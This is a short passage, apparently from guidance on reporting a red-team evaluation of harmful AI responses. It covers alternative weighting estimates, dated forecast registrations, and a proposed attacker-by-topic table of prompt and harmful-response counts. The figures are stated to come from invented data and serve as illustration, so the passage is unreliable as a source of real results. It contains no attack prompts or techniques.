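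| Alternative weights | Estimates with no weights, capped weights and correlation weights | 16.4%, 2.86% and 2.36% |

The report should also give the date the evaluator finalized the forecast and the scoring rule. Because OpenAI dated its registrations, readers can tell which forecasts it made before the release and which corrections it made after the results.

The most useful addition would be a table with one row for each attacker-topic pair, giving the number of prompts and the number of harmful responses. For the invented data, the table would have 80 rows and reveal no prompts or names. Readers could use it to recompute the clustered standard error, try other topic shares, or replace the forecast shares with the real ones after release.
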